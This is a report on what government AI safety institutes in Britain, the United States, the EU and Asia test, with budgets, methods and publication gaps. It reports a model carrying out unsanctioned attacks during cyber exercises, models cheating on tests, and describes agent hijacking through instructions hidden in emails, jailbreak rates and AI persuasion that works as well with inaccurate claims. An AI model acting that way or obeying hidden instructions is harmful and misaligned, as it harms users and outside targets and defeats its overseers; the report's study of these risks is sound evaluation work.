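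The accident shows how narrow a finding of "no sabotage" is, since a model that behaves well in the situations testers thought of can still behave badly in others. It doesn't prove the earlier tests wrong, because Mythos 5 is a newer model and attacking strangers during a cyber exercise is different from sabotaging an employer's research. AISI now tests directly for this kind of attack. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

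AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister goes further than any of these results. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believes, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. AISI's tests support only parts of this forecast.

### Persuasion

AISI's most thorough published work outside cyber is on persuasion. Its first large study had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It found that larger models are more persuasive, but that training a model to persuade increases persuasiveness more than size does. It also found that the methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate.

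That study left open how models compare with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers registered their designs and main analyses in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

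The first three experiments were before-and-after surveys on British policy proposals, with a text conversation of about 14 minutes in between. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unpolitical. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debating champions, most of them with large cash prizes to play for:

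| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

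The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

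The fourth experiment measured behaviour by comparing how much Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 hired canvassers increased donations to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model's effect was about 3.2 times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is clear (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

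Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than giving away one's own money, and the canvassers, who are used to talking to people, had to type. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but nobody has yet measured the effect of many.

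### Fraud, emotional reliance and other social harms

AISI has also studied how people use AI in everyday life. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Another survey suggests that about 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the internet.

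AISI's work on crime is less extensive. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which falls somewhere between steps 2 and 3. On child sexual abuse material, it has described how it works with government and outside experts but has published no test results. The public evidence therefore puts this work at step 1, though the law also limits such tests.

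### Who did the work and who paid

None of these publications gives a budget. Many of them do name the teams, contractors and partners involved:

| Domain | Step | Documented resources | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 4 | AISI's own specialists; RAND as contractor | The RAND trial was probably expensive, with 157 participants |
| Biology and chemistry | 4 in biology, 3 in chemistry | Experts with doctorates, who set the scores to beat | AISI had the use of a laboratory, perhaps a contractor's or another agency's |
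| Safeguards | 4 | A red team led by Xander Davies; work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Gray Swan | The companies bore part of the cost through access and staff time |
| Loss of control | 4 for behaviour, about 3 for ability | The same red team; early access to Claude models | Building imitation workplaces took mostly staff time |
| Persuasion | 4 | AISI funding; participants from the recruitment platform Prolific; AppcoUK canvassers | About £340,000 in payments to participants and persuaders |
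| Nuclear and radiological | None | None | None |

The persuasion figure is an estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues publish their rates of pay, and we can assume that each conversation took 20 minutes including the surveys:

| Payment | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| People to be persuaded in the four experiments, at £12 an hour | £76,000 |
| Both sides of the 9,475 conversations in the selection tournament, at £12 an hour | £76,000 |
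| Canvassers, at £140 an hour | £93,000 |
| Debaters' pay, preparation, coaching and bonuses | £65,000 |
| Other persuaders' pay, and prizes | £32,000 |
| Total | £342,000 |

The true total is probably higher, since persuaders also had to wait for partners. Even so, the payments come to only about 0.5% of AISI's £66 million annual budget, but they are about eight times the earlier estimate for a small persuasion study with 1,090 people in each group. AISI's money clearly mattered, because the researchers recruited the largest samples that their budget, schedule and Prolific's pool allowed. Staff mattered too, as five of the paper's eight authors work at AISI, some of them jointly with Oxford.

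Money affects the testing of safeguards and loss of control less directly. Davies is credited on both sabotage studies, so a small group of specialists evidently handles a wide range of work. Those studies also needed access to models before release, which AISI can't buy.

### What AISI leaves out or keeps private

Neither the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) list of research areas nor the *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes nuclear or radiological weapons. The list alone is weak evidence that AISI doesn't test these risks, because AISI presents it as a set of examples and it also omits chemistry and biology, which AISI certainly tests. The institute's blog is stronger evidence, because none of its posts from February 2024 to late November 2026 is about nuclear or radiological subjects. AISI may do such work in secret or leave it to the agencies that employ weapons specialists, but it hasn't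 publicly explained the omission.

AISI doesn't test for bias because ministers removed it from the institute's remit. It also excludes most economic and environmental effects because, it says, it studies social harms closely tied to what models can do. The boundary isn't strict, since in early 2026 AISI ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks.

AISI's publications are a poor guide to how much it tests each risk. Of about 40 blog posts in 2026, eight mainly report how well models perform at cyber attack, while only two, both from October, concern biology. Biology results are more dangerous to release, so the difference may reflect secrecy more than effort. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also withholds the transcripts of persuasion experiments, because they contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive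 models. The Indian Express reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

Recent models show the same gap between testing and publishing. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By late November the institute had not posted about the results on its blog.

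Some tests are also shallower than AISI would like. The institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't retrain them and doesn't always give them as much computing power as they could use or build tools suited to each one. Its researchers also receive no information about how developers train their top models. The government has been less forthcoming about these limits. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan described AISI's general role and named no weakness.

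### Inspect, a public tool for testing

Part of AISI's spending helps other testers. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running tests on language models. Testers can write a set of tasks in Inspect, run the tasks on different models, let the models use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and have another model mark the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, isolated environments for running agents safely, and a program for searching the records of what agents did.

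According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, and so do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. They argue that it could become the industry standard and greatly reduce costs for new testing firms if the government keeps supporting it.

AISI doesn't publish what Inspect costs or saves. As an illustration, if three engineers would need six months to build similar software, each institute that adopts Inspect would save about $270,000. That is 2.7% of CAISI's annual appropriation, or more than 13% of a $2 million budget. Ten such institutes would save $2.7 million in total, while AISI pays to maintain a single version.

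The savings are largest at step 2, where an institute needs little beyond software and questions. Inspect doesn't provide a virologist to judge answers or the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The ready-made tests are public, so they become less useful over time. AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks private, so an institute that wants to repeat AISI's biology tests has to write new questions or persuade AISI to share its own.

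## Which risks has the American centre tested?

CAISI's published tests reach step 4 of the coverage scale for cyber attack, where it used AISI's cyber range, and for one part of safeguards, the hijacking of AI agents. CAISI has published nothing on nuclear and radiological weapons, and its published tests of the other risks go no further than step 2. Its actual coverage may be higher, because it has completed many more tests than it has published.

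### The joint tests of 2024

The centre published its first results while it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes joint tests with the British institute of two models before their release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development, as well as Claude's safeguards. The American side relied mostly on public sets of questions and tasks and compared each model with earlier ones, so its share of the work was at about step 2.

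The later model assessments on the list are all of Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. This follows the administration's instruction, in its AI Action Plan, for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This last test is CAISI's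 only published work on persuasion and social harm, and it belongs at step 2 because CAISI measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Lutnick announced these results with the claim that "American AI dominates", which gives readers a reason to look for bias. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It is reassuring that CAISI later published a comparison that favoured DeepSeek, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

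The V4 evaluation also shows what a small team can do well. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, including two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a well-known public test of software repair, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

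To combine such scores, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability $c$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and picks the values that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d-c)/400}}$$

V4 has an ability of 800 and GPT-5.5 has 1260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

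CAISI expresses these abilities as a lag in months behind American models. This suits its duty to track international competition but is less useful for judging danger. If American models became able to help novices make a weapon ten months ago, a Chinese model eight months behind can do it too.

### Cyber attack

The most detailed report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It uses two main cyber tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers give the model a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and the model must build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking challenges.

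| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

These tasks are more realistic than a set of questions, but CAISI gives no human scores for them, so they fall between steps 2 and 3. CAISI reached step 4 later in July, when it and AISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones". AISI's specialists had built that range, which saved CAISI roughly $270,000, based on the earlier estimate.

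The joint test also included ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32%. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, up from 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so chance or small changes in set-up can apparently move a score by a few points.

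CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Other testers measured different gaps. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

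AISI's warning about small token budgets might seem to apply to CAISI, which limits each attempt at a CTF-Archive challenge to 1 million tokens. But these are weighted tokens. CAISI counts text that the model writes in full, new text that it reads at 23%, and all the text that it reads, including repeats, at 2%. Agents reread their whole history at every turn, so the last category grows quickly. Suppose an agent takes 150 turns, and in each one writes 2,000 tokens and receives 1,000:

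| Type of text | Tokens | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 300,000 | 100% | 300,000 |
| New text that the model reads | 150,000 | 23% | 34,500 |
| All text that the model reads | 33.5 million | 2% | 670,500 |
| Total | | | about 1 million |

CAISI's limit allows this agent to process more than 33 million ordinary tokens. AISI apparently counts reread text towards its limits as well. It puts the cost of an attempt at "The Last Ones" with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, which at DeepSeek's prices would buy only about 340,000 tokens of newly written text or 82 million of reread text. If AISI counts the same way on its narrow tasks, CAISI's budget is far above AISI's 2.5-million-token limit and somewhat below its 50-million-token limit.

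### Hijacked agents and other safeguards

An agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of them, such as to forward the user's passwords, and the agent may obey it. This is called agent hijacking. It differs from a jailbreak because the user is not the attacker. But tests for both measure whether a model's protections hold, so safeguards is the closest of the six domains.

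CAISI has worked on hijacking since before it was renamed, and has built a private test called HijackEval. Models work as agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. In the 2025 evaluation, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Some agents sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware inside the simulation.

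CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 attacks that anyone can find online, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instruction. It chose the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that lucky attacks wouldn't inflate the result. None of them worked. CAISI then had an automated system invent attacks and refine them against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The second test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, but it still belongs at step 4 because the attacker adapts to the model in a realistic setting.

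CAISI's tests of harmful requests are simpler. It put 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, with and without public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which require building a working attack but include no stated malicious intent.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer could look as dangerous as a right one.

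CAISI also left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results therefore show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompting. An attacker with some technical skill could remove the refusals and get more harmful help from the model.

### Who tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks?

CAISI's public evidence on chemistry and biology consists of the 2024 joint tests, the biology safeguard questions, the DualChem set that Scale AI developed with CAISI, and general science benchmarks. The general benchmarks provide little evidence about weapons risk. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Taken together, the evidence puts both chemistry and biology at step 2.

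CAISI employs specialists in chemical and biological risks. It has advertised for biologists, including a lead with top-secret clearance. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial source, lists a chemical and biological team among six technical teams in April 2026. These specialists presumably run tests that CAISI doesn't publish.

CAISI depends on other agencies for classified knowledge. The formal channel is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included ten Energy Department laboratories. Three of the department's laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons or their components.

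Borrowing staff from the laboratories could greatly expand what CAISI can test. Ten specialists lent for four weeks would provide 1,600 hours of work, worth $160,000 at the rate assumed earlier. CAISI could find that money, but it couldn't hire ten weapons scientists for a month on the open market.

NIST's current list of CAISI's duties still includes developing methods and conducting tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, but it doesn't mention the TRAINS taskforce. The centre's publications don't include any results from the taskforce either.

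The division of labour was clearest under the Biden administration. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made the Energy Department responsible for classified nuclear and radiological testing and gave the AI Safety Institute the unclassified work. Developers can also go to the department directly. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the department's weapons laboratories, had been assessing its models for nuclear risks and had helped build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

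A fair rule is to count a test as CAISI's coverage if CAISI commissioned it, helped to design it or took part in running it. DualChem and the Kimi K3 test therefore count for CAISI, and RAND's trial of cyber novices counts for AISI under the same rule. The nuclear assessments of Anthropic's models don't count for CAISI, though they do count as coverage by the American government. A comparison of whole governments would probably favour the United States in the nuclear domain, but it would also have to include whatever Britain's weapons scientists have tested in secret.

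### Agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, so CAISI now has agreements with most of the leading American developers. These agreements let it run models in ways an ordinary customer can't. For its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters around them switched off.

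The White House had the announcement of the three new agreements taken down within weeks, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The announcement was still missing from NIST's list of the centre's publications on 24 November. The agreements seem to have stayed in place, since Financial Express (2026) described CAISI in August as working with all five companies.

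CAISI also works with other partners at little cost. It runs its agent tests on Inspect, AISI's free software. It has agreements with the non-profit OpenMined to do research and with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy.

### The halt of June 2026

In June 2026, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The stated reason was that the administration needed time to implement an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. The order was probably Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes as setting up classified benchmarking of models.

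The Hindustan Times article also reports a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. OpenAI and other companies defended the centre. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have taken sides in the dispute. The White House said only that the whole administration was working closely together.

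The security argument for secrecy has some merit, since a detailed report on how a model attacks networks could help attackers, but institutes can still publish results without that detail. CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain scores and methods but no working attacks, and AISI publishes results in the same way.

The halt was also either partial or short. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came after that. These and the V4 evaluation in May make four reports on frontier models in 2026, the same number NIST said it could publish in 2027 without a budget increase.

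In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and on 8 November the Associated Press wrote that it "has stopped publishing research". That statement is wrong if it covers research on Chinese models. As of 24 November, NIST's list included all three assessments released since June, as well as new guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. The Associated Press doesn't name the members of Congress or report any answer to them.

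Reports on American models are missing. The June order doesn't fully explain this, because even before it, CAISI hadn't published a full assessment of an American model's dangerous capabilities since the joint tests of 2024. The order may have formalised an existing practice. Developers who share their unreleased models may not want the results made public, an obstacle that doesn't arise with open-weight models.

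Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### What outsiders can and can't judge

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only a handful of its publications by then reported the results of one. Outsiders could therefore see perhaps a tenth of its work. The unpublished tests could raise its position in several domains:

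| Domain | Published step | Best public evidence | Why the true step could be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 4 | Kimi K3 on AISI's range | Already at the top, though CAISI may have ranges of its own |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | Joint tests of 2024; DualChem | CAISI has cleared specialists and can test in classified settings |
| Nuclear and radiological | None | None | CAISI may help the Energy Department with its tests |
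| Loss of control | 2 | Software and AI development tasks | CAISI may have tested behaviour in unreleased models |
| Safeguards | 4 for hijacking, 2 for harmful requests | HijackEval; 30 malicious cyber requests | Developers give CAISI early access |
| Persuasion and social harm | 2 | Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers | Little reason, since it isn't among CAISI's named priorities |

The published evidence on loss of control covers only what models are able to do. CAISI has written about models that cheat on tests, but it has published no experiment on whether a model would sabotage its user's work or resist being shut down.

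For biology and chemistry, CAISI's true step could be anywhere from 2 to 4, because we don't know how thorough its unpublished tests are. A classified biology test could be an excellent trial with novices or a short list of questions. Ignoring these tests would be a mistake, because it would make CAISI look worse for withholding details that could help a weapon maker, which AISI also withholds.

CAISI could narrow this range without revealing anything dangerous. For each test, it could publish the domain, the number of attempts, whether people attempted the same tasks, and whether the model's safeguards were on. AISI did something similar for its trial of novices writing virus protocols, publishing the size of the effect but not the protocols.

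### Skilled staff with little authority

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led language model alignment research at OpenAI. The published reports support this view. CAISI checked that it was running Chinese models properly by reproducing their developers' scores, and it gave error margins for its results. Its private software test revealed a weakness in DeepSeek V4 that did not show up in the benchmarks its developer chose.

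According to the same article, the centre lacks money, authority and influence. Its budget is about a sixth of AISI's even with the temporary loan, and no law obliges a company or another agency to act on its findings. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI played only a small part in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do, but neither appears to have affected the outcome much.

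The two views are compatible. CAISI's staff can produce good evidence on the questions they get to work on, but they don't control which results are published or whether anyone in the White House uses them. More money would let them build their own cyber ranges and run trials with novices, but it wouldn't by itself have given CAISI a say over Mythos. H.R. 9363, the bill that would write CAISI into law, would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, though companies would still be free to ignore its findings.

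## What can the smaller institutes test?

Most published tests by the smaller institutes fall between steps 2 and 3 of the coverage scale. The institutes ask models translated questions or give AI agents tasks from public collections, and they have largely left laboratory trials and large cyber ranges to Britain. The EU AI Office is the most likely to go further. This part of the European Commission enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, which gives it legal powers over developers, and it has hired outside evaluators to study five kinds of risk.

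The table shows multi-year sums as yearly averages. The dollar amounts assume $1.17 to the euro, $0.78 to the Singapore dollar, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and $0.70 to the Australian dollar. A joint test counts for every institute that took part, and a blank cell doesn't mean zero.

| Institute | Annual money | Technical staff | Domains in published tests | Strongest published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
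| EU AI Office | €3.0 million ($3.5 million), for outside evaluators only | More than 20 | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |
| Japan | | | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |
| Singapore | S$10 million ($7.8 million), for the whole host centre | | Cultural bias; safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | People from nine countries probing models; public agent tasks |
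| Canada | C$10 million ($7.2 million) | | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |
| South Korea | | | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |
| France | | | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |
| India | | | | |
| Australia | A$7.5 million ($5.2 million) | | Safeguards, fraud and cyber, jointly | Public agent tasks |

Canada's figure comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), which gives an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. The yearly average is worth about 70% of CAISI's appropriation. (Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, but here that name always means the American centre.)

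Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and the S$10 million a year is the average yearly value of the centre's S$50 million grant. The grant started in October 2022, before the institute existed. It covers five years, according to Aw, in *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities*, and also pays for research on privacy and other digital technologies. The institute could therefore have received at most S$10 million from it in an average year, and the grant runs out around September 2027.

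Australia's institute started with much less than its average annual budget. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports A$29.9 million over four years, but only A$3.5 million in the first, leaving A$8.8 million a year for the other three. At the earlier estimate of $180,000 a year per specialist, the first year's money would pay for about 14 people and nothing else. Sources differ slightly on the total, but not enough to matter here. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* gives A$29.8 million, with further money from 2029–30, and ADM+S, an Australian research centre, gives A$29.4 million.

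Australia's institute advises the government and has no power to regulate. According to ADM+S, the institute's head, Kate Conroy, wants it to deal with both immediate harms to Australians and the risks of frontier models. It was still recruiting in early 2026, so its own tests will take time.

### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its powers, none of which AISI or CAISI has. The Commission can request access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

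The office also receives test results that others have paid for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, commits those with the riskiest models to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own. These developers must send the office any resulting reports.

To use its powers well, the office needs people who can design tests and spot weaknesses in a developer's evidence. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit, or at least 21 people, have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. The office was still hiring in July 2026, when the European Commission (2026) advertised for technology specialists to work on supervision and enforcement.

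For the rest of its expertise, the office turned to contractors. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of risk, and their contractors have similar tasks:

- hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should trigger action;
- build new tests that only the Commission can use;
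- fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- run complex tests on request, such as attacks on safeguards and uplift studies;
- brief the office regularly on new models, techniques and incidents.

The remaining lot pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents. The lots total €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The division between lots comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who helps companies bid for EU contracts. The post's figures add up to the newsletter's total.

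| Lot | Subject | Value | In dollars | Known lead contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | $2.1 million | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber attack | €2.0 million | $2.3 million | |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | $2.1 million | |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | $1.4 million | |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | $1.4 million | Technopolis Group |
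| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | $1.3 million | |

Only two lead contractors appear to have announced their contracts. One is FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, whose post *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks, as partners. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, weapons and test engineering. FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

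Technopolis Group, a consultancy that previously helped the office prepare the code of practice, leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

Both contracts last about three years. If the others do too, the whole tender is worth €3.0 million a year, about 4% of AISI's budget. That would pay for about 20 specialists at $180,000 a year each. With the office's own technical staff, there would be roughly 40 people for five risks. That is eight per risk, not far below the estimated ten testers per domain at AISI. But the office's staff also have to read developers' reports and enforce the law.

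The money buys more testing in some domains than in others. The cyber lot could pay for several ranges at the estimated $270,000 each. Half of the loss-of-control lot would pay to time people on a set of week-long tasks and then test about five models. The manipulation lot is about three times what AISI seems to have paid the participants and persuaders in its four experiments comparing models with expert humans.

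Biology is harder to fit into the budget. One laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' would use about two-thirds of the money for the first lot, not counting the cost of the laboratory. That money also has to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and all the workshops and briefings. The contractors will probably rely on question sets and specialist tasks, perhaps with a small study of how well novices can plan an attack.

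The first lot is still unusual because it publicly includes nuclear weapons, and AISI and CAISI have published no tests on them. But without access to classified knowledge, the consortium can test a model using only open sources.

None of the contractors' tests or risk models appears to have been published yet. This is only weak evidence that the work is late, because the contracts began around January 2026 and the new tests are meant to stay private. Outsiders may never be able to judge how good the tests are unless the Commission publishes at least the methods and the number of attempts.

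The EU also depends on foreign expertise. According to the action plan, most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for biological threat evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU and the US use the same small group of specialists. This makes their results easier to compare, but a mistake in SecureBio's methods could affect both.

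The Commission wants to support a European capacity for evaluating AI models, which must cover cyber security, and plans to launch a call for it with a target date of 2027. A second project, due by the end of 2026, is a secure platform where European organisations can try out AI for cyber defence. It will adapt existing cyber ranges where possible, and users will pay their own costs. The platform is meant for finding out whether a model is useful to defenders, so it shouldn't count as testing for danger, although the same ranges could be used for both.

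### Singapore and Japan: languages and everyday applications

Singapore and Japan concentrate on how models behave in Asian languages and in products already in use. Singapore AISI and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital regulator, lead the country's work on AI testing. The Digital Trust Centre lists the institute's areas of interest as testing, safe design and deployment, content assurance and governance.

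In late 2024, IMDA held a competition in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to show cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. A participant might ask a model to write a story about a thief and a banker, then check whether it always gave the thief a name from the same ethnic group. Someone from outside the country might not recognise the names, so an institute in London couldn't easily run this test with its own staff. The competition is more thorough than an automated question set, but it has no human score to compare with the models', so it belongs between steps 2 and 3.

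Singapore also tests finished applications. In a 2025 pilot, IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. An application can fail even when the model inside it is sound. For example, a hospital assistant might accurately summarise the wrong patient's notes, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024 within the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, has a similar focus. Its guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to check in systems built on language models:

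- toxic output;
- misinformation and manipulation;
- fairness and inclusion;
- high-risk or unintended use;
- privacy;
- security;
- explainability;
- robustness;
- data quality;
- whether others can verify how the system works.

A company about to launch a chatbot could work through this list, but only the item on high-risk or unintended use comes close to covering whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

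Testing models in languages other than English suits small institutes. They can test open-weight models and finished products without asking an American developer for early access. They can easily find native speakers, and the answers they mark aren't secret. These tests also cover a gap in English-only testing, because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language.

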